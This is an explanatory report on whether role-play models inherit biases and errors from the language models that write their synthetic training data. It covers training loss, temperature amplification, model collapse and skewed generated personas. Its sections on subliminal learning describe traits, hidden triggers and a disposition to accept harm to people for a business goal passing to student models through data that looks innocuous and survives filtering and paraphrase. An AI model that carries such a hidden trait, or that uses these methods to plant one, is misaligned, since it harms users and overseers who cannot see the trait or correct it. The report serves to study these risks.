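# Do role-play models inherit the biases and errors of the language models that write their training data?

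## What is a role-play model, and where does generated text enter its training?

A role-play model is a language model that speaks as a given character. Sometimes a written instruction is enough ("you are Sherlock Holmes; answer as he would"), but often a developer trains the model further on examples of characters talking. The character may come from a novel, a film or a history book, or a user may invent one. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and companionship among the uses. It also cites a trade report from May 2025 that credits the chatbot service Character.AI with over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. Researchers also use models in place of survey respondents, participants in social experiments, and patients whom medical students can interview.

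*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Role-play made up more than half of the use of open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. The category is broad and includes adult content as well as role-playing games. The study comes from OpenRouter itself and a venture-capital firm, so it is best read as a picture of one company's customers in 2025.

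Open-weight models are also the ones that outside developers can retrain. Retraining takes a lot of dialogue, which since 2023 has often been written by another language model. The generator is the model that writes the training data, the student is the model trained on it, and synthetic dialogue is conversation written wholly or partly by a language model. If the generator makes nearly every nurse a woman or gets a composer's biography wrong, the student may learn that bias or error along with the character's voice.

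The retraining usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning. A developer starts from a model that already handles language and supplies many examples, each with a character profile *C*, an input *x* (what the user said) and a reply *y*. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the example replies more probable. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *C*; θ)

over all the examples. Nothing in this sum separates what belongs to the character from what belongs to whoever wrote the reply. If every pirate in the data says "matey" and also closes with a kindly offer of further help, training raises the probability of both.

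### One character through the pipeline

An invented character begins as a persona, a short description of a person such as "a night-shift nurse who restores old radios". A generator may have written even the persona. Persona Hub, a public collection that several projects draw on, consists of synthetic one-sentence personas, and *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 10,500 of them. The possible fault at this stage is omission. If the generator seldom writes personas of farmhands or pensioners, the student will get little practice at playing them.

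Next the generator expands the persona into a character profile, a longer description with history, traits and manner of speech. In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have it generate a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality. The one-line persona specified only a little of the experience, so the generator fills in the rest from its own associations with nurses. Suppose it produces Maureen Tully, 52, born in Cork, patient and warm.

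A bias is a systematic departure from a stated reference, such as population figures, human text or the source book. It shows only across many profiles, each of which may be sound on its own. If 97 of every 100 nurses in the profiles were women and the workforce figure were 88 (both numbers are invented), that would be a social bias, meaning one that concerns groups of people. Ordinary quality control is unlikely to catch it. Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4o write seven-part profiles and removed 333 invalid ones after manual checks and format filtering, but checking profiles one at a time doesn't correct a skew among the valid ones.

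A conversation with Maureen also needs a user, and a language model can play that part too. In the pipeline that the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B wrote the users' turns and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the characters'. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) reports that user turns generated by models often sound conspicuously written, with narration mixed in, and cites other studies that found simulated users verbose, assistant-like or unrealistically patient. The student can copy these habits directly only if the users' turns are training targets. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains only on the lines of the character in question and treats everyone else's as input. A student trained this way does not learn to talk like the simulated user, but it does learn to respond to someone unrealistically patient,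 which may prepare it poorly for real people.

The character's replies carry most of the risk, because they are the text that the student learns to reproduce. Suppose a user asks Maureen, the nurse, why her 1950s radio hums. If the generator's reply gives the loudspeaker as the cause when a worn-out capacitor is more likely, the training data contain a factual error. If the reply makes her lecture like an electrical engineer, the fault is in character fidelity, or how closely a model's words and acts fit the character it plays. The replies can also carry the generator's own style. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, a project on anime and television characters, noticed that a chatbot's manner of talking still came through when they prompted it to be somebody else. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CharacterGLM*, found that GPT-4's Chinese dialogues often read like formal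 written prose, so they had paid workers reword the text to sound more like speech before training.

Most projects use automatic filters, which take less work than rewording. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes one that deletes any profile item with no matching reply in the conversation. For example, if Maureen's fear of flying never comes up, the filter removes it from her profile. This improved character consistency in the report's own comparison. But the filter only checks whether profile and reply agree, and a false or stereotyped reply can match its profile. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had the generator attach a confidence score to each question and answer and used the scores to discard weak pairs, which would still let through errors the generator was confident about.

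Filters can also add bias. *DynSess* (2026) built 50-turn training dialogues for 2,000 personas from ten-turn pieces, each time keeping the candidate with the highest automatic score. Any trait the scoring method overrates will be over-represented in the resulting dialogues.

The generated text is then used to train a student model, which already has knowledge from its earlier training. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained copies of Meta's LLaMA 7B to play nine different people, including Beethoven, on scenes written by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. When they asked one version of their Beethoven how to write a quick sort in Python, it answered, using knowledge that came from LLaMA. Fewer than a hundred "protective" scenes per character, in which the character is baffled by such questions, were enough to stop this.

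Other errors are harder to trace to a source. The trained Beethoven model generated a claim that his mother worked as a seamstress in Vienna and helped him during his early years there. Maria van Beethoven died in Bonn in 1787, five years before her son settled in Vienna. The error may have come from a scene written by gpt-3.5-turbo or from LLaMA 7B, but Shao and colleagues do not trace it to either.

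Last, the developer checks how well the student plays Maureen, usually with a judge model, a language model that scores or filters the output of others. If the judge also generated the training data, it can favour the student trained on that data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3, trained copies of one student on each set of answers, and had the three generators judge the resulting students in pairs. Their score measures how far the win rate each judge gave its own student lies above the average of the two judges' rates for that student, so zero means no favouritism. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was about 24% when the student was Mistral-7B and 28% when it was Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and LLaMA it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the pair.

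Those were general questions, with no characters involved, but role-play projects often have the same arrangement. In Character-LLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models or ChatGPT wrote the scenes and interview questions and marked the answers. Lu and colleagues concede that gpt-4o's small lead over gpt-3.5-turbo on the RoleMRC test may be partly due to gpt-4o having written the data. *DynSess* uses one simulated user, deliberately made rather passive, to build the data, train the model and evaluate it. If the model learned bad habits from that user, a test with the same user might never reveal them.

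### Who wrote the words

Published datasets differ in how much of this work a generator does. In the Ditto project, the student model does nearly all of it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, have Alibaba's Qwen-Chat write questions and replies from Wikipedia articles and then fine-tune the same model on the result. The table compares Ditto with five others.

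| Dataset | Team | Characters | Who wrote the character's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM | Shao and colleagues | 9 | gpt-3.5-turbo, working from Wikipedia |
| RoleLLM | Wang and colleagues | 100 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with film and television scripts as source material |
| Ditto | Lu and colleagues | about 4,000 | Qwen-Chat, working from Wikipedia |
| ChatHaruhi | Li and colleagues | 32 | Scriptwriters and novelists (22,752 dialogues); chatbots (31,974) |
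| CharacterGLM | Zhou and colleagues | 250 in the public part | Paid workers and fiction writers, plus GPT-4 text that workers reworded |
| CoSER | Wang and colleagues | 17,966 | The authors of 771 books |

The right-hand column covers only speech, and a dataset with human speech can still contain much model-written text. In CoSER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the profiles and inferred some of the characters' thoughts and actions. For CharacterGLM, Claude 2 wrote alternative wordings of the profiles. A bias in how a model describes people can therefore enter the training data through the profiles as easily as through the dialogue.

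Language models are still used to write training data for role-play models. *ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether a character behaves as it should at each point in a novel's plot, used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to write three training replies for every combination of question and stage of the story.

The most obvious reason to use generated text is cost. Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*, describe crowdsourcing as expensive, slow and hard to extend to new subjects. They add that it introduces annotators' biases, so human dialogue is not a neutral standard either. Cost also limits the size of human datasets. The public part of CharacterGLM's human role-play has 1,034 conversations, whereas OpenCharacter's release has 306,000 generated question-and-reply pairs for 20,000 characters. A developer who wants a model that can play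 any character a user invents needs examples of very many different people, and paid pairs of workers will not produce enough of them.

For some characters, there is also nothing to collect. Maureen, for example, has no lines at all. *HonkaiChat* (2025) aimed to train a model to play March 7th, from the game *Honkai: Star Rail*, and had to create a dialogue dataset because the character was too new for training texts to exist. Li and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with minor characters, who have too few lines in their own stories.

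### What would count as inheritance

In this report, a student model inherits a fault from its generator when training on the generator's data makes the student show that fault more strongly than it otherwise would. Establishing this requires three findings: the generator has the fault, the data contain it, and the student shows it more than the same student trained on other data. Studies of generated text can supply the first two findings, but the third requires a training experiment.

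A student model can share its generator's bias without having inherited it. Suppose 97% of the nurses the generator invents are women, the training profiles contain the same share, and the trained student also makes 97% of its nurses women. The student may have had this slant all along, because it learned its language from much the same web text as the generator. To check, the developer trains a second copy of the student on profiles by human writers. If that copy also produces 97% women, the generator's data made no difference and the student did not inherit the bias, however biased the data were. If it produces 90%, the other seven points came from the generator.

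Testing whether a student model inherits faults from the model that wrote its training data requires two copies of the same student, fine-tuned on the same prompts and the same amount of data, with only the writer changed. Comparing the student with itself before fine-tuning is not enough, because any fine-tuning changes how a model answers, whoever wrote the examples. Li and colleagues came close to this design in *Preference Leakage*. They also started from students that had not yet had instruction training, since that training might already have included another model's output. However, they measured favouritism by judges, not faults in the students' answers.

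The choice of the other writer matters too. Swapping GPT-4o for Gemini would expose model-specific faults, which are peculiar to one generator. Shared faults, which are common to most current generators, would appear in both students and cancel out of the comparison, so detecting them requires human text as the control. The same distinction affects whether multi-source data, from several generators, could be any safer than single-source data, from one.

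Two of the role-play projects already contain something like the required comparison. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA 7B on RoleLLM's generated data and another on raw script dialogue, then scored each by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. The copy trained on generated data scored 36.2, the copy trained on scripts 8.1, and LLaMA without either 16.9. The large gap suggests that generated data helps a model give usable answers. But GPT models wrote much of the reference text, so a model that had picked up their phrasing would score higher for it, and the score doesn't measure social bias.

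ChatHaruhi describes a more relevant comparison but gives no quantitative results for it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of ChatGLM2-6B on the 22,752 "original" dialogues and another on both the original and simulated dialogues. The first copy may not be a clean control. They planned a further version that would use "original character utterances rather than ChatBot-generated dialogues", which suggests that a chatbot wrote some of the replies in the original set.

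## Why would a model take on the faults of the model that wrote its training data?

Few role-play projects have made that comparison cleanly, but fine-tuning gives a reason to expect a student model to inherit its generator's faults. When the generator wrote the example replies, the student scores best in training by repeating the generator's habits as often as the generator does.

### The training loss

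Averaging the training sum Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *C*; θ) over the examples and reversing the sign gives the loss, a number that training makes as small as it can. Take one character profile and one user message. Write *q*(*y*) for the probability that the generator gives the reply *y*, and *p*(*y*) for the student's probability of the same reply. Over many examples the average loss approaches

L = −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

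where the sum runs over all possible replies. Adding and subtracting Σ *q*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ *q*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) + Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)] = H(*q*) + KL(*q* || *p*)

H(*q*) is the entropy of the generator's replies, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the student. KL(*q* || *p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* and *q* agree on every reply. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's distribution is exactly *q*.

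This loss depends only on the data, not on whether the data is true. If the generator states the wrong birthplace for a composer in 5% of its replies, a student that matches it perfectly will do so 5% of the time too. A student that always gave the right birthplace would have a higher loss.

### One word choice, with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that locksmiths are male in 60% of human-written stories and 80% of the generator's. The student starts at 60% because it first learned from human text. Its loss on the generator's stories is then −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.592. At 80% male the loss would fall to 0.500, which is the generator's entropy, and at 90% it would rise to 0.545. Training therefore moves the student from 60% towards 80% and no further, so the student copies the generator's bias.

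Amplification, where the student ends up more skewed than the generator, has to come from somewhere else. One common cause is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous a model's word choices are. A temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Below 1, it makes likely words likelier still. At a temperature of 0.7, the generator's 80% becomes

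0.8^(1/0.7) / [0.8^(1/0.7) + 0.2^(1/0.7)] ≈ 0.727 / (0.727 + 0.100) ≈ 88%

The training data now contain 88% male locksmiths, and a student that fits them perfectly learns 88%.

If the developer dilutes the 88% data half and half with human stories, the percentage falls, because the student learns the average of 88% and 60%, about 74%. With several generators, *q* is likewise the average of their distributions. Users rarely see a model at temperature 1, so the table includes results for when the developer also runs the finished student at 0.7.

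| Training text | Male share the student learns | Male share when the student runs at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories only | 60% | 64% |
| Generator at temperature 1 | 80% | 88% |
| Generator at temperature 0.7 | 88% | 94% |
| Half generator at 0.7, half human | 74% | 82% |

In the last row, running the model at a low temperature removes more than half of the benefit of the human text. Anyone who measures inheritance therefore needs to run both students and the generator at the same temperature.

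### Why the copy is rarely exact

The table assumes a perfect fit, which real fine-tuning doesn't reach. The student begins with its own habits and moves away from them in small steps. In the locksmith example, let *z* be the logarithm of the odds that the student writes a man. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *q*, so each step is proportional to the remaining gap. With a step size of 1, the first step takes the student from 60% to about 65% and the second to about 68%. If the developer stops early, the student's habits end up somewhere between its old ones and the generator's. A student that already made 80% of its locksmiths men would inherit nothing, because the gap would be zero.

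Small datasets reproduce the generator's bias less accurately. If a generator makes 80% of its locksmiths men, a sample of fifty will typically include between 37 and 43 men, or 74% to 86%, by chance alone. If the dataset has only one locksmith, the student has a single example to learn from.

A small student may also lack the capacity to store all the conditions under which the generator's behaviour changes. For example, a generator might make locksmiths male 95% of the time in stories set in 1900 and 65% of the time in modern ones. If half the data come from each period, a student that can't distinguish the periods will fit the data best by making locksmiths male 80% of the time in both. Its overall slant matches the generator's, but its modern stories are more skewed than the generator's.

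The last brake is the method of training. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W₀, it learns

W = W₀ + (α/*r*) BA

where B has only *r* columns and A only *r* rows. The number *r* is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out, earlier research found that LoRA often learns new tasks less well than full fine-tuning and forgets less of what the model knew before. On that basis one would expect a low rank to limit inheritance. Their own experiments, on a stranger kind of inheritance, found the reverse.

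### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A reader could find the locksmith bias by counting locksmiths, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described traits that pass through data with no visible sign of them. They told a generator model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the generator and was not given the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl far more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

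According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurs when the training data is code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found it for learned skills and hidden triggers as well as simple preferences, though the students never reached the generator's level.

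Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why this happens. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ₀ + δ be the generator's weights once it has the trait. On any set of inputs, a small change δ shifts the generator's outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A single training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the generator's (here with a squared-error loss and step size η) changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The component of that step in the direction of δ has the sign of

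δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step never moves the student away from the generator and normally moves it slightly closer, whatever the inputs are about. If δ gave the generator its preference for owls, the student picks up a little of that preference too.

The argument requires both models to start from the same weights. If their weights are unrelated, a given weight has a different function in each model, so δ has no particular meaning for the student. The argument also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement near the shared start that does not guarantee what happens over the many steps of real training.

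Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied how one model takes on another's traits over many training steps, using a small image classifier. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained one copy to recognise digits, then trained a second copy, from the same initial weights, only to match the first one's spare outputs on images of pure noise. Without ever seeing a digit, the second copy classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly towards it 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight alignment from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the second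 copy still learned to match the spare outputs.

This theory doesn't fully explain the owl experiment, because an instruction doesn't change a model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. They extracted this vector and removed it while the generator wrote its numbers, leaving the instruction in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Students trained on numbers written without this removal developed a closely aligned vector of their own. The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four animals, the extracted vector didn't affect the model's stated preferences, and none of the four transferred.

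### Is the effect a product of low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is largely a "fragile artifact" of LoRA settings and the surrounding prompt. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks and found that the trait passed strongly at middle ranks but weakly at very low and high ones. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

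Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the inverted U came from using one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving generator, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not work as well as adding more examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions on training and larger datasets both favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists.

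Other results also show that LoRA isn't necessary, so the effect shouldn't be called an artifact of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained the effect with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained it with full fine-tuning, using generators that had a steering vector instead of an instruction. This is bad news for role-play, where low-rank training and large datasets are both standard practice. OpenCharacter's 306,000 pairs are of the same order of magnitude as the dataset with which full fine-tuning transferred the trait.

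The June paper's other finding still holds. Nief and colleagues found that the trait appeared mainly when the test prompt matched the training prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt gave an answer containing "wolf" 50% of the time under that prompt and 13% of the time with an empty one, against a baseline of 9%. Role-play training uses a different profile for every character, which might weaken a hidden trait or tie it to whatever the prompts have in common. None of these studies tested either possibility.

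### Generators and students from different families

In most role-play projects, a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude writes the dialogue and an open-weight model from another company learns from it. The theorem does not guarantee that traits transfer between such pairs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. Later measurements show that transfer drops sharply between model families, but not to zero.

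Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two student models on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from 0 in 1,000 before training.

Tang and colleagues varied what the generator and the student model had in common. They trained thousands of students and counted how many ended up preferring the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a generator without that preference.

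| What generator and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

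Shared starting weights clearly help transfer in Pythia, but some transfer occurs without them. Many of the largest cross-model effects there came after long training that also damaged the students' command of language, so a normal project may see smaller effects. When the student learned from the generator's full next-word probabilities instead of its text, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs of the same model. A developer who buys finished dialogue from a commercial service can't use that method because they don't have access to the probabilities.

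Number lists are a poor stand-in for dialogue, because ordinary language can carry a trait in ways that any model can pick up. In the phantom transfer experiment, a generator with a strong preference, such as for Catholicism, answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the preference. Student models from other families still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 of those answers. A stricter filter roughly halved the transfer in low-rank students. Much of the transfer is ordinary copying from hints that the first filter missed.

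Tang and Yen's experiment in *Imprinting* (2026) is the closest to a developer's situation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for the sake of a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and they kept only the questions that both versions had answered correctly. To test for inheritance, they then fine-tuned identical student models on one version's answers or the other's.

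The students were tested on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and someone's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious generator and 31% after learning from the other. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM, avoided it 52% and 28% of the time. The generators themselves scored 56% and 25%, so the students picked up much of the difference between them from correct answers to science questions. The effect was weaker when Mistral-Small wrote the answers, and the Granite students barely differed.

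Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of positions in the text, where the two generators would choose different next words. Leaving those positions out of the training loss cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Having a third model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the gap in any of the nine combinations they tried. The two generators were deliberately made to differ, so the gap between students of two ordinary commercial models would probably be smaller. Still, the results show that a student from another model family can absorb a disposition that no reader would notice in the data.

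The Ditto project, in which Qwen-Chat trained on its own dialogues, is the opposite case. The generator and student had identical weights, which is the best condition for hidden transfer. But this also meant the generator had no traits to pass on that the student lacked, except those its instructions brought out.

### Training on generated text again and again

Some role-play data pass through more than one model before they reach the student. For RoleMRC, gpt-4o wrote profiles from personas that another model had written. If later models then train on the student's output, errors can build up with each round. Researchers call the extreme outcome model collapse.

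Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. According to Scimex's news summary, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, the models lost the less common lines of text, and nearly all the models tended to repeat phrases.

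Rare things disappear first because a random sample can easily miss them. If a set of 10,000 personas includes one lighthouse keeper, and a model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 10,000 new personas, the chance that none is a lighthouse keeper is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With five lighthouse keepers in the original set, the chance is under 1%. Once the occupation is gone, no later model trained only on generated personas can recover it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds before a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's count in the original text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds two sources of loss besides sampling, the limits of what a model can represent and the imperfections of training.

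Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that these experiments threw away the old data in every round, which developers seldom do. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose steadily when each round's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

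They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. When new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data are added to the old, the error added in round *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², because each round's data are a smaller share of the total. The total error then never exceeds about 1.65 times the error added in the first round, however many rounds there are.

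This result is less reassuring about bias, for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as the "real" data, so accumulation kept the models close to that starting corpus and any biases it had. The proof also assumes that each round's data are an unbiased sample from the current model, which isn't true at a low temperature. In the locksmith example, if the human stories start with 60% men and every round samples at 0.7 and replaces the old data, the share reaches 92% after five rounds. If the data accumulate in equal batches instead, it reaches about 67%, so accumulation greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that models degraded faster under replacement at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

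By late 2026 researchers were mostly arguing about the conditions under which collapse happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions, and cites evidence that biased selection of samples speeds it up. Selection can also help. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple two-class problem that a filter can rescue generated data even without access to the right answers. If the filter keeps correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, a model trained on unlimited data succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ). For a filter that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, that limit is 75%. A filter that shares the generator's blind spots keeps both kinds equally often, which lowers the limit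 to 50%, the same as with no filter. *SynthSentry* (2026) adds that all the known remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows the generator or has reliable labels.

Papers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, whereas *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error well above what the same amount of natural data would give. A model that makes 80% of its locksmiths men in every round has not collapsed by the first definition, and might not have by the second if its text is otherwise good. Because a bias can persist while error stays stable, we need experiments that track social bias itself over several rounds of fine-tuning.

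Role-play developers can also start each new character model from the same base model, which gives them an advantage over the setup in the collapse experiments. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes between passing only the data from round to round, as these developers can, and also passing on each model's weights. Restarting from the base model prevents changes in the weights from accumulating, but any slant in the dialogue still carries over to the next model.

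## What slants do generated personas and dialogues contain?

A student model can only inherit a slant that its generator's text contains. Most researchers who have measured such slants wanted to simulate surveys or test how well models play characters, not to train role-play models. But the models they tested, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, are the kind that developers use as generators. The tested models also did the same work of inventing people, describing them and speaking for them.

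### Politics

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether simulated Americans become more politically skewed as a model writes more of each persona. They used US Census Bureau data, and no language model, to create records for 1,000 people per state with realistic combinations of age, sex and race. Six open-weight models then added detail to these records. In the most restricted version, the model chose income, education and job type from fixed lists. In a freer version, it also described the person's political affiliation and leisure interests in its own words. In the freest, it wrote a whole description from the census record, much as OpenCharacter's generator expands a one-line persona into a profile.

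The instructions asked for unbiased and diverse personas, and a language model then read each persona and voted on its behalf. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, personas containing only census data came closest to the real 2024 presidential result. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the detail, and with free-form descriptions every state went Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, even though the real results were probably in the models' training data.

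To compare a simulated vote with a real one, Li and colleagues used the score

1 − W(*p̂*, *p*)

where *p̂* is the simulated level of support, *p* is the real one, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a two-party vote it is just the difference between the two shares. If a simulation gave the Democrats 65% in a state where they really won 48% (invented figures), the score would be 0.83.

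In each simulated vote, one model writes the personas and another votes as them, so the slant could come from either. Li and colleagues therefore had each model vote using personas written by the others. The bias appeared in these combinations too, so it doesn't depend on a model reading its own writing. They call the bias universal, which is slightly too strong, because their appendix reports that Yi-34B, a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI, leaned substantially to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

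Perhaps the generators wrote few liberal opinions, and the voting models assumed that warm, sociable people were Democrats. A sentiment analysis showed that the personas became more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. In the free descriptions for Florida, words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were prominent, and words for hardship were missing. The cross-model runs don't rule this explanation out, because if all the voting models make the same association, swapping one for another won't reveal it.

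Voting models also add errors. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used personas that a statistical method had assembled from census and commercial data. Given only these demographic details, GPT-4o put the Republican share of the 2020 vote about 23 points too low on average across 21 states. But when the personas described real respondents to a 2016 election survey, the same kind of prompt gave the Republicans 63% of the two-party vote, against 48% in reality. A single simulated election is therefore weak evidence about its personas. The drift that Li and colleagues found is stronger evidence, because the voting model stayed the same while the personas changed.

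The drift also extended to questions unrelated to elections. With more model-written detail, the simulated Americans increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could not tell which version was closest to real Americans' preferences.

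### Who the models invent

In that study, the census fixed everyone's age, sex and race. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose all three. The researchers gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to fit each one. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions about temperament, such as whether the person keeps in the background at parties, and none of them mentions demographics. The researchers repeated this ten times per model, and the demographic shares barely changed between runs. The table gives the averages.

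| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Christian | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 0% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 33% | 76% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 43% | 61% | 0% |

The personas from every model averaged about 30 years old, lived mostly in big American cities and worked in fields such as technology, finance and design. Black people made up less than 1% of every population, and no population included Muslims or Jews. However, the models differed greatly in the gender and religion of their personas.

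There is no exact standard to compare these populations against. GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires while imitating a group that was 79% female, with an average age of 19, so neither an even gender split nor a national census quite fits. But the same answers can't imply both a population of men and one that is 91% women.

Amidei and colleagues then altered the answers to give everybody the highest score for psychoticism, Hans Eysenck's term for a trait linked with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed below 1% with the other three models. The researchers knew of no evidence connecting the trait with LGBTQ+ identity. This is worse for role-play than a skewed average, because a developer who orders a batch of hostile characters could receive profiles that link hostility with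 gender identity, and a student model might learn the association.

Generated characters may also share a set of values. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models answer ten questions from international values surveys as members of 234 occupations. It placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with survival to self-expression. Averaged over the five models, the answers for most occupational fields fell near Protestant Europe and its Western neighbours. Answers were more secular for accountants and security analysts and more traditional for religious occupations, but they covered only a small part of the range found among real countries.

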